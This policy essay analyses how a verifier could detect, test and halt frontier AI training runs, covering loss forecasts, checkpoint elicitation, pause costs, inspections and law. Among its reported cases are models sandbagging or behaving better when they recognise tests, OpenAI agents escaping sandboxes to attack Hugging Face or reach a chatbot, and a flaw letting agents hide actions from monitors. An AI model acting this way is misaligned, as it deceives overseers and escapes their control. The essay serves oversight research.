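GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. A verifier using a loss limit of 0.89 would have raised a false alarm about GPT-4.5 and missed o3, which scores 12 points higher. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound.

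The same is true of Anthropic's older models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, but they score 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also finds that progress on the public version of the index accelerated at roughly the time the industry turned to RL, with the best score growing almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two years before.

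The newest models in the same disclosure are kinder to Pachocki's idea. 凤凰网 gives both figures for seven Anthropic models from the second half of 2026 and the weeks just before:

| Anthropic model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
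| Unreleased, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

A straight line fits every score in this table to within three points, and each fall of 0.01 in loss goes with a gain of about 5.6 points. A verifier who sees the loss months before the model is finished could use this line to make a useful forecast. But the table covers only seven models from one company, Anthropic, which was probably improving its RL during the same months, so some of the gains that appear to come from pretraining may have come from RL. The forecast would also have failed in 2024, when OpenAI's new RL methods added 22 points at almost the same loss. Loss seems to predict ability reasonably well as long as a developer's later training changes gradually, and a verifier would have to keep checking that this was still the case.

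(These losses cannot be compared with OpenAI's. Each company measures on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable, as Faisal notes.)

Kaplan also objects that developers could manipulate the figure. Under a limit on loss, a developer benefits from making its model look worse, and 凤凰网 lists ways to do this, such as changing the learning-rate decay at the end of training, adding a second training goal, or testing the model on text in an unfamiliar format. The model could still be just as good after RL, and customers don't pay for low loss, so the developer would give up almost nothing. To lower the model's score on a broad set of ability tests, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

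In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model never writes the letter Z, so it gives every Z in the test text a probability of zero. The negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so the model's loss is infinite too, however capable it is otherwise. An auditor would notice this at once but would probably miss some subtler versions. Auditors could read the training code, look through the data, and train the model a little further to see whether its predictions improve suspiciously fast. Some cases would remain open to dispute. For example, a company might have good technical reasons to train its model to predict several tokens at once, and this might worsen the model's ordinary loss.

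Davidmanheim thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to manipulate than loss, though he agrees that sabotage on a known dataset would be trivial. The verifier has little reason to believe a high loss if the company reports it for a dataset it chose. Manipulation is still possible if the verifier chooses the text and can examine the checkpoint, but it is more likely to leave traces.

The remaining objection is that Kaplan expects a cap on pretraining alone to cause a shift towards RL, which he believes would be more dangerous. RL rewards a model for scoring well, so a flaw in the scoring can teach it to cheat. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has evidence that faulty RL environments contributed to some recent incidents.

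As further support, Kaplan compares four Claude models that went through the same batch of later training. An automated audit scored each for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against its developer's intentions. The scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, so the models with stronger pretraining behaved better. Kaplan calls this preliminary, and the evidence is much weaker because Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may have made it behave better than usual.

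However, OpenAI has found, according to 凤凰网, that models can do more tasks without writing down their reasoning as their loss falls, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects the models that do the monitoring to improve as well. Neither company has shown which of the two dangers is greater. The dispute matters more for a binding limit than for a warning, because developers would have less reason to shift their work into RL if a verifier used a low loss only as a reason to look more closely.

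### Other measures, and the case for a limit anyway

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: the finished model's general abilities, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, including how far people are still involved. Anthropic plans to admit outside evaluators, and Kaplan wants them to check these figures on unreleased models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI has also committed to admitting such evaluators.

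These measures would catch o3, which a loss limit would have missed, but most of them are available later because they need a model that has already been through RL. At the imagined site, the loss would be available from month 21, and a full ability score only around month 26, a month before the staff start to use the model. Kaplan links his measures to Amodei's proposal that, for a set number of days after training, a company would not use a new frontier model to develop more capable AI. This would make up for some of the delay by giving evaluators time to finish their tests, although the model would already exist.

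Larsen and colleagues consider the simplest version of Pachocki's idea, in which companies train no model with a lower loss for at least a few months. They conclude that this limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down. They think RL alone may already be enough to turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build even stronger systems despite the limit.

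They also raise Lifland's point that unused algorithmic advances could let a company that broke the rule, or a rival that stole the advances, catch up very quickly. They would therefore also like to limit research into pretraining algorithms. Partly for this reason, Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, calls limits on individual models a fundamentally bad way to slow AI down.

Larsen and colleagues answer that a limit would still give people more time, and that an incomplete rule is harmful only if it displaces a better one. They expect that outsiders would notice the worst manipulation and could then improve the standard. They support the limit only if a reasonable third party judges compliance, which Pachocki's post does not provide for.

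Their argument is convincing for a limit that companies adopt voluntarily and revise as they learn, but less so for a verifier deciding whether to halt a particular run. The verifier needs evidence about that specific model, and only ability tests currently come close to providing it.

### Testing during training

Companies already commit to some testing before a model is finished. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) provides for tests during development as well as before deployment. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. For each danger, it defines a High level, which requires safeguards before release, and a Critical level, which requires them during development.

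The Critical level for cyberattacks, for example, covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. If a model reaches that level before OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, the framework requires the company to halt further development. A verifier could adopt this kind of rule for the middle stage, because it ties a halt to what the model can do instead of the size of the run.

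Some of the thresholds would give very late warnings. One sign of Critical self-improvement is that, for several months, a generation's worth of progress takes about four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Nobody could measure that on a checkpoint. The framework also has an earlier sign, an AI agent that does research at a superhuman level, but testers would need a convincing way to recognise one. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that abilities of this kind are getting harder to measure.

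A verifier would have to decide how often to test checkpoints. OpenAI can now improve a model without a major new training run, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a growing set of automated tests that can keep up with frequent updates. Experts still do slower "deep dives" to check that the automated tests measure the right things. A verifier could likewise run automated tests on, say, every tenth checkpoint and do a deep dive when the results change sharply.

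When OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May, it still called the 2025 document the foundation of its approach. By August, when it disclosed the early signs of Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI considered its original December 2023 framework obsolete for models that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI has since called for documentation in reinforcement learning. Ideally, this would be a full safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a risk is acceptable, but the company is still working towards that.

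Suppose that RL at the imagined site lasts eight weeks, and that the model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks rises by five points a week, from 20% to 60%. The verifier tests a checkpoint once a week and gets the results three days later. If the danger line is 50%, the model crosses it at the end of week six. In the worst case, the model crosses the line just after a test, and the verifier finds out ten days later, with four days of training left and another month before the staff begin to use the model.

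Results are also noisier when the test has fewer tasks. With 100 tasks and a success rate near 50%, chance typically shifts the result by about five percentage points, as much as the model gains in a week. With 400 tasks, the typical shift is half as large. A verifier that reacted to every weekly rise would often react to noise.

### Bringing out what a checkpoint can do

The tests have a more basic weakness during pretraining, when a model may score badly even if it has learned the answer. A model that has only learned to predict text may respond to an exam question by writing another exam question, since that often comes next in a document. Raschka describes pretraining as the phase that gives a model knowledge, and later training as what lets the model access it. The software around the model then helps it apply that knowledge by giving it tools and keeping it working on a task.

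A raw checkpoint has only the first of these, so its scores can be far below those of the finished model. In the OpenAI figures, GPT-4o scored 127, and more RL brought o3 to 149 from nearly the same loss. GPT-4o had already been through later training when it was scored, so the gap between a raw checkpoint and the finished model would be larger than this 22-point difference.

Evaluators can close part of the gap with elicitation, trying to bring out abilities that the model has but does not show. They would first copy the checkpoint so the operator's run could continue undisturbed. They could then train the copy through a short learning-rate decay, because a mid-run checkpoint is usually a little worse than it would be after one. Next, they would train it briefly on example questions with good answers, give it the tools a real user would have, and run the tests.

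The extra training can take little compute. If it takes 1% of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run, that is 10^24 FLOP. A trusted facility with 6,000 chips, each running at 40% of a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, would need about five days. The operator's own 100,000 chips could do it in seven hours, but the verifier would then have to make sure the operator did the training properly, because an operator that wanted a low score could choose poor examples or stop early.

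Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors run a similar training pass if they suspect a company has deliberately hidden a model's abilities. They admit that a company might find training data whose effects are hard to undo this way.

Brief training also can't reproduce months of RL. If a treated checkpoint can carry out a dangerous task, the finished model very probably can too, and the verifier has strong grounds to act. If the checkpoint fails, that is much weaker evidence about the finished model, because the ability may appear later. A verifier could allow for this by acting at a lower score. On the index, it might treat a checkpoint at 127 as a possible 149. This would flag a future model like o3, but also models whose developers never planned that much RL. The operator's declaration could help distinguish these cases if it stated how much RL was planned.

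### Models that recognise a test

A test is also less informative if the model can tell it is being tested. Test questions often look different from real requests, and a capable model may notice. It might then behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately do worse, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's framework lists sandbagging as a concern that needs more research.

Suppose a model can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks, but it recognises half of them as tests and deliberately fails those. It scores 30%, well under a danger threshold of 50%, and the verifier lets the run continue. Deliberate failure can only make a model look less capable than it is, because a model cannot fake a working attack that it is unable to carry out. A high score is therefore still good evidence of danger, but the verifier has much less reason to be reassured by a low one.

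Tests of how a model behaves, such as whether it tries to evade monitoring, are affected more, because the reassuring result is good behaviour, which a model can produce when it knows that someone is watching. This makes Fable 5.2's low score for misaligned behaviour hard to interpret.

The problem is likely to grow. In a passage Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects models to become more aware of both tests and training as their loss falls. Awareness of training could also undermine elicitation. Extra training normally makes sandbagging harder, because it rewards correct answers and keeps adjusting a model that fails on purpose. But a model that recognised the extra training might answer correctly during it and still underperform on purpose in the test that followed.

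OpenAI's framework offers two responses to sandbagging: find a way of testing that overcomes it, or assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. Loss could help set that limit. It is harder for a model to fake than a test score, because pretraining adjusts the model towards better predictions at every step and the verifier can measure loss on ordinary text that does not look like a test. If other models with a similar loss and a similar amount of RL scored about 180 on the index and this one scored 150, the verifier would have reason to distrust the lower score. The gap might have an innocent cause, such as RL that had gone badly, so it would justify questions and more thorough elicitation before a halt.

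## How would a run be inspected or halted?

A run continues while the verifier asks questions and tests checkpoints, unless someone pauses it. Pausing is technically easy because the operator can resume from the last checkpoint. A checkpoint stores the parameters, the running averages that the training method uses to size its updates, and the run's position in the data, so training can continue almost exactly as before.

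### The price of a week

Take the run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips. Suppose the operator saves a checkpoint every hour, each chip costs $2 an hour, and a restart takes two hours. A week's pause then costs about $34 million:

| Item | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Work since the last checkpoint, on average | 50,000 | $0.1 million |
| Restarting | 200,000 | $0.4 million |
| A week of idle chips | 16.8 million | $33.6 million |

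The pause adds roughly a quarter to the 29-day run's total cost of about $139 million, nearly all of it for idle chips. An operator that gets a few minutes' notice can save a checkpoint just before stopping and avoid the cost of redoing work since the last one. In reinforcement learning, the operator may also lose some of the model's unfinished attempts, since a single task can take hours.

The operator can reduce the cost of a pause by using the chips to serve customers, but this makes it harder for the verifier to confirm that training has stopped. An idle H100 draws only a small part of its 700 watts, so even an hourly power reading would show that all 100,000 chips had stopped. If the chips switch to inference instead, total power draw may hardly change, and the verifier needs a signature check or something similar.

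A delay would also shrink a developer's lead over its rivals. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A one-week delay would use up about 4% of that lead, but a company only a month ahead of its closest rival would lose a quarter of its lead.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. On July 20 it discovered that agents it was testing were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Thousands of agents had escaped their sandbox, the closed environment where OpenAI tests unreleased models, and hundreds had joined the attack, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*.

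OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from producing output in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It also paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Kahn dates the pause to late July, but OpenAI didn't announce it until August 18. OpenAI gave the early evidence about Astra's hacking ability as a second reason for the pause. Much of the two weeks had probably passed by August 7, when OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level.

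The first pause was partial, and parts of it lasted much longer than two weeks. Engineers secured each kind of work separately before restarting it, beginning with safety research, and a significant number of Astra workloads were still stopped on August 18. OpenAI also held back its largest planned RL run while it looked to smaller runs for evidence that its models behaved as intended. The company reports "great cost and delays" from the security work, and the table above does not include that expense. An operator that stops because something went wrong has to fix the problem before it can use the checkpoint.

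The second pause began with an agent training on a search task on September 20. The agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it could still reach the service that translates web addresses into network addresses, and it used that service to send questions to a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

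OpenAI stopped only the affected run at first. It later extended the pause to all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports. Before resuming, the company had to confirm that the gap was closed and attack its own defences again to look for others. Teams of AI agents tried to break out and found more unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. Training resumed on October 1, eleven days after the incident, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

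Instead of resuming the original run, OpenAI planned a new one with better alignment training, TechSpot reports. In the example above, abandoning the run on day 20 would waste $96 million of computing, almost three times the cost of a week's pause. If the fault lay only in RL, the operator could go back to the pretrained model and lose less. A pause is therefore cheap only when the operator can safely continue from a recent checkpoint.

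OpenAI made both decisions to pause itself. Under its 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the group's advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI also chose the conditions for resuming and judged whether it had met them. Anthropic, its main rival, did not do the same and argued in August that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

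The two cases are good evidence that a leading developer can stop its most advanced training and restart it within two weeks. They are weak evidence about a halt imposed from outside, because OpenAI wanted to stop, knew which jobs to stop, and had no reason to hide any of them.

### Stopping a job in 35 seconds

After the first pause, OpenAI began requiring staff to pause a training run or test if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. The September failure showed that even good alerts are of little use if the mechanism for stopping a run does not work.

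In November OpenAI described *Control Room*, its central system for stopping jobs. Monitoring models read the reasoning and actions of the model in training. When a monitoring model or a person decides to stop a job, Control Room receives the job's identification number. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it does not. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions briefly before rechecking them, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026). OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

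If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, every request fails until it works again. A halt therefore no longer depends on a message getting through, as it seems to have in September. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that frontier training now runs without an internet connection, and that a job stops automatically if the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

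The 35 seconds start when someone decides to stop the job. If an alert took 15 minutes and the staff used their full half hour, the job would have run for more than 45 minutes after the first sign of trouble, which is still a big improvement on September.

The system also works by refusing requests for model output. This suits RL, where the model has to produce attempts before it can learn from them. Pretraining doesn't need model output, so a verifier could not assume that refusing these requests would stop it. To stop pretraining, the operator would have to end the job in the software that assigns work to the chips, or cut the power.

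Control Room belongs to the operator, who can restore any permission they withdraw. A verifier could adapt the design so that the chips need a new permission every day, signed by both the operator and the verifier, and stop if either withholds it. This would give the verifier great power over a company's whole business, and someone with a stolen key could shut down a data centre. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with any verification tool that can also enforce a rule, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each use.

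### From an alarm to a decision

An inspection might go as follows at the southern site from the earlier example. The operator has declared only work for customers but is secretly using the 100,000 chips for a 29-day run. The durations in this example are invented.

On day 1, the power test raises an alarm. The verifier saves the raw readings and checks them against the site's list of harmless rhythms. It asks the operator for an explanation within two days and orders it to keep all logs and checkpoints in the meantime. The operator might name another kind of work, such as scientific computing, which the verifier can check, or it might admit to a run and file a late declaration. If the operator refuses to answer, an agreement can treat the refusal itself as a violation. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors already presume a violation when a state will not cooperate.

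If the answer is unconvincing, the verifier moves the power meter on day 4 to a point between any batteries and the chips, and fits probes to a random sample of chips. Inspectors then spend three days at the site. They count the chips, look for broken seals and unmetered cables, copy the hashes of the saved checkpoints, and interview the engineers separately about what the chips were doing.

The next step is to test a checkpoint in a trusted facility. The extra training to bring out its abilities takes five days with 6,000 chips, and the tests take one more day. Two days later, on day 15, the verifier decides whether to close the case, impose conditions or order a halt. By then the operator has done about half of the computing. If the agreement forbids any undeclared run above a certain size, the verifier can skip the checkpoint test and decide on day 9.

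Pausing the run before the site visit can save some of this time. If the verifier had the run paused on day 4, the operator would still have 25 days of computing left when the decision came. The 11 idle days would cost about $53 million.

A halt order should also state the conditions for lifting it and who checks that they have been met. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, Reuters reports. A verifier that lifted a halt on such an assurance would again be relying on the operator's unverified claims.

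### Six sources of evidence

Each step needs evidence that the operator cannot easily control. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways, or "layers," of getting it. A full version of any one layer could verify compliance on its own, and several together would cover each other's weak points.

| Layer | What it could add to an inspection | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Logs of what the chips did | Chips may come from suppliers the verifier does not trust |
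| Taps on the network between chips | Copies of the traffic, to compare with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Outside sensors, such as power meters | A check on the declared work and its total amount | Needs a trusted facility to re-run work |
| Whistleblower programmes | A first tip, or the location of a hidden site | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
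| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts of the same job | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence about sites nobody declared | Hard for other countries to verify |

The first three layers are the most precise, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until researchers have made substantial progress. The last three need no new technology. An inspection in the next year or two would therefore rely heavily on people, even if an instrument gave the first alarm. Interviews take longer to arrange than meter readings, but only people can explain what a run is for.

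Chip logs and network taps help only where the verifier has installed them. To find a hidden site, the verifier depends almost entirely on tips and intelligence, supplemented by satellite images.

METR's assessment of Anthropic is one of the best examples of inspection by people so far, even though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The arrangement worked because both sides had agreed to it. Anthropic would have had much more reason to resist if METR had been able to stop a training run. A halt order based on secret evidence would also be harder to defend to the public, or to an allied government that had not seen the evidence. One solution is to let a second group of inspectors see the full file and say only whether they agree.

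### Inspectors who are already there

Much of the delay in the 15-day example comes from getting access. Scher and colleagues would avoid that delay by giving inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips from the start. Their November 2025 draft agreement would gather large groups of chips in monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Over time, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could do some of this checking, which would allow more kinds of use with fewer inspections.

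The draft's ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would also make the decision simple, because it would depend only on the run's size. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, would have been illegal under the ban. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they expect negotiators to adjust it. With a limit this low, inspectors would also stop many harmless runs.

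A council led by the United States and China would govern the agreement, and each country could also verify the other's compliance independently. If a state broke the rules, the others could impose sanctions and visa bans and, as a last resort, disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist yet.

Permanent inspectors have a precedent in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. It let the United States and the Soviet Union each station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants, where for 13 years they checked what left through the gates. Checking the gates would be less effective for AI because a trained model, unlike a large missile, can be sent out over a cable.

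For suspicious sites without permanent inspectors, the draft agreement relies partly on challenge inspections, which one country demands at short notice. Under the detailed procedure in the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, a member can demand such an inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the other member cannot refuse. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country, and may then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site.

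These deadlines would be too long for AI. Together they come to five days, and a million chips could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in three. The convention also lets the inspected state protect secrets by covering sensitive equipment and logging off its computers. Those measures are reasonable when inspectors are looking for chemicals, but they would defeat an inspection of a training run. An AI agreement would need shorter deadlines, a duty to leave the chips running or freeze them in place, and another way to protect secrets, such as a trusted facility. Its members might also need to be more willing to demand inspections, since no member of the chemical convention demanded a challenge inspection in that convention's first 25 years.

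### Who may order a halt

No such agreement is in force, so an outsider who wanted to halt a run today would have to rely on ordinary law, most of which concerns a model's release.

The European Union has gone furthest in giving regulators power to inspect and restrict AI models. Under the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, ask for access to a model and its source code, and evaluate the model directly or through independent experts. If an evaluation raises a serious concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model that is on the market. Developers that do not comply can face large fines.

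The Act does not expressly let the Commission stop a training run. The Commission treats a model's life as beginning with pretraining, so it might argue that pausing a run is one way to reduce a risk. The developer could reply that the Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission's power to impose fines began only in August 2026, so the courts have had little chance to settle the question. The provisions on general-purpose models mainly cover documents and access to the model, which would help with testing a checkpoint but not much with visiting a data centre.

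In the United States, even President Biden's executive order, since revoked, gave no official a specific power to stop a run. California's SB 53 works indirectly, by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that had promised to halt at a certain level of danger and then carried on could face a penalty, but the maximum is $1 million per violation, while a week's pause in the example costs $34 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on disclosure and fines.

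New federal powers are possible but do not look close. In the summer of 2026, members of Congress were preparing an "AI Kill Switch" bill, which has not become law. In September, Trump agreed with Chinese President Xi Jinping to share information about AI's dangers and coordinate on safety. He then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

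The difference between release and training matters in practice. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, and the one that reached a chatbot in September, escaped while OpenAI was training or testing them. A regulator with complete control over releases could not have prevented either incident, because there was no release to block. Such a regulator also could not stop a company from training a model only to speed up its own research.

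### What the operator still has

An operator whose run is halted still has its latest checkpoint and could resume training from it elsewhere. The parameters of a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary storage drive and can be copied over a 10-gigabit-per-second network link in 11 minutes. If the verifier stops the 29-day run on day 22, a secret site with 10,000 chips could finish the remaining quarter of the training in about 70 days.

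The operator may not need to finish pretraining. In the earlier example of a loss forecast, the model was within 0.02 of its final loss with a fifth of its pretraining still to go. A checkpoint that close to the finished model is already a good starting point for RL, so an order that stopped only pretraining could lead the operator to start RL a week early.

The verifier can have the operator encrypt the saved checkpoints with a key that neither side can use alone, then use the hashes to check that the sealed files are the right ones. Neither measure rules out another copy made before the inspectors arrived. Deleting the files doesn't rule that out either, and it destroys evidence and prevents the run from resuming where it stopped if the alarm turns out to be false.

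The staff also keep what they learned. If they continue to improve their methods at Epoch AI's median estimate of threefold a year, a run that takes 29 days today will take about 17 days after a six-month halt. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, and would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. The research restriction is probably the hardest part of their agreement to enforce, because a few people can test an idea on a small number of chips and write nothing down.

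Finally, the chips remain usable after a halt. The operator could start a different run on them, or generate training data for a model elsewhere while appearing to serve customers. Stopping a single job causes little disruption but doesn't prevent either of these. Switching off the whole site does, but it also cuts off customers who have nothing to do with the run. As a middle option, the verifier could allow only inference on models it had already checked, and use the signature check to watch for anything else.

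## How do delay and error compare with acting earlier or later?

The operator may already have a useful checkpoint by the time a verifier halts a run. Acting during construction would avoid this problem, but waiting for the finished model would let the verifier learn much more about the danger. The table compares the three stages, with warning time counted up to the day the operator's staff start using the model.

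| | Construction | Middle stage | Finished-model tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual warning time | About two years for a new site, none for rented chips | Six months at the imagined site, days for a small update | A few weeks at best |
| What the signal establishes | The operator could train a large model | The operator is training one, and roughly how large | What this model can do |
| Main source of false alarms | Ordinary commercial data centres | Other work with a similar rhythm, and harmless training | Noisy scores near the danger line |
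| Main source of misses | Rented chips and sites nobody has found | Disguised runs, RL and small updates | Abilities that the testers fail to bring out or the model hides |
| Cost of acting wrongly | Delay to a site worth about $4.5 billion | About $34 million for a week's pause of 100,000 chips | Lost sales and research time, though the chips can do other work |

Analysts rarely misidentify a new data centre in a satellite image, but the building is weak evidence of a forbidden training run. If one of 500 large sites will host such a run and the verifier suspects them all, 0.2% of its suspicions will be correct. Tests of a finished model, by contrast, are more likely to miss a danger than to raise a false alarm. A model that breaks into a well-defended test network is clearly dangerous, but one that fails may just have been tested poorly.

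### A rule from nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same choice between speed and certainty for decades. Their guiding rule is to detect a theft of nuclear material before anyone could turn it into a weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, applies this rule using two figures. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material that could be enough for a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. "Conversion time" is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts if it already had the factories, tested methods and all other components.

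The agency's timeliness goals are target times for detecting a diversion, meaning the removal of material from peaceful use. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, quotes the goals for states where the agency has not ruled out undeclared nuclear activity:

| Material | Conversion time | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | One month |
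| Compounds of these, including unused fuel | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

For metal, the one-month detection goal is longer than the conversion time. A state could finish its bomb parts on day 10, and inspectors who noticed on day 30 would still meet the goal. Cochran considers the conversion time realistic, since he estimates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He finds the one-month goal puzzling. A presentation by Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) still lists that goal, alongside the conclusion that timely detection is not possible for such material.

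Cochran also objects that both periods are far too short for diplomacy, because a month is not enough time for the agency's staff to report to its board and for the board then to report to the UN Security Council. Response time would matter for AI too, since an alarm before the end of a run is useful only if it leaves time to respond. At the southern site in the earlier example, the verifier decided 14 days after the alarm. With a response that slow, the alarm has to come in the first half of a 29-day run, and no alarm during a three-day run is early enough.

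Conversion time applies well to AI. An operator with an empty field is about two years from a new model. One with 100,000 working chips is 29 days from completing a run of 10^26 FLOP, and one with a checkpoint from three quarters of the way through that run is about a week away. A verifier could use these times to decide how often to check, taking satellite images of building sites every few months and power readings from operating sites every day.

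Nuclear inspectors also have to look for a series of small thefts, which the IAEA calls protracted diversion. Cochran describes a plant that reprocesses 80 tonnes of used fuel a year, containing about 800 kilograms of plutonium. The plant's records can be off by 0.5% to 1%, or 4 to 8 kilograms. Eight kilograms is what the IAEA calls a significant quantity, roughly enough for one bomb. A plant ten times as large could lose that much in about a month without the loss exceeding the error in its records. Power measurements have a similar weakness, because a larger site can hide more computing within the measurement error.

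The comparison with plutonium theft fails in other respects. A careful count can reveal that plutonium is missing, but secret training leaves every chip in its rack, so even a perfect inventory wouldn't reveal it. Recovering stolen plutonium also undoes the theft, whereas inspectors who seize a model can't be sure that nobody has another copy.

A compute threshold also goes out of date much faster than a significant quantity, because better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability. The agency's figure for plutonium is based on the physics of bombs. Critics argue that it is too high, but it does not need revising every year.

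Roberts writes in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that the IAEA also lacks the resources to meet its own goals at every facility, and that many of these facilities pose very little risk. He says the agency is moving towards judging each state as a whole. AI verifiers would have less trouble with routine checks, because a power meter can check a data centre all day without an inspector present. They could still run short of people if the meters raised too many alarms.

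### How often an alarm is right

At a 1% false-alarm rate, Kimpson and colleagues' five-minute power test produces about three false alarms a day at an innocent site, and more than 1,400 a day across 500 such sites. A verifier that investigated every site with an alarm would investigate about 94% of innocent sites each day.

The verifier therefore has to combine the evidence over time, as in Kimpson and colleagues' day-long test, with its detection rate of 87% for the strongest disguise and its designed false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Suppose the verifier starts this test afresh every morning at 500 sites, one of which is hiding a run. On an average day it can expect 0.87 true alarms and 499 × 0.001, or about 0.5, false ones. The chance that an alarm is right is:

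0.87 ÷ (0.87 + 0.499) = 64%

That figure is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. At the 0.15% rate observed in the simulation, only 54% of alarms would be correct.

The calculation is even more sensitive to how common hidden runs are. It assumes that one is in progress on the day of the alarm. If only one 29-day run takes place each year across the 500 sites, the chance that one is in progress on a given day is 8%, and an alarm is right only about 12% of the time. The verifier receives about 180 false alarms a year.

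A second check can improve these odds considerably. Suppose inspectors visit each site that sets off the day-long alarm and use a method with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the two checks' errors are independent, the inspectors confirm 0.87 × 0.9, or 0.78, true alarms a day and 0.499 × 0.05, or 0.025, false ones, so 97% of confirmed alarms are true.

| Evidence about a site | Chance of a hidden run if one is in progress at the 500 sites | Chance if there is one such run a year |
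|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Alarm in a given five-minute window | 5% | 0.4% |
| Day-long alarm | 64% | 12% |
| Day-long alarm, confirmed by the second check | 97% | 71% |
| Day-long alarm, not confirmed by the second check | 16% | 1.4% |

A verifier that acts only when both checks agree is more certain, but it catches 78% of hidden runs instead of 87%. If the second result is negative, the site still has a 16% chance of hiding a run (middle column), about 80 times that of a site picked at random.

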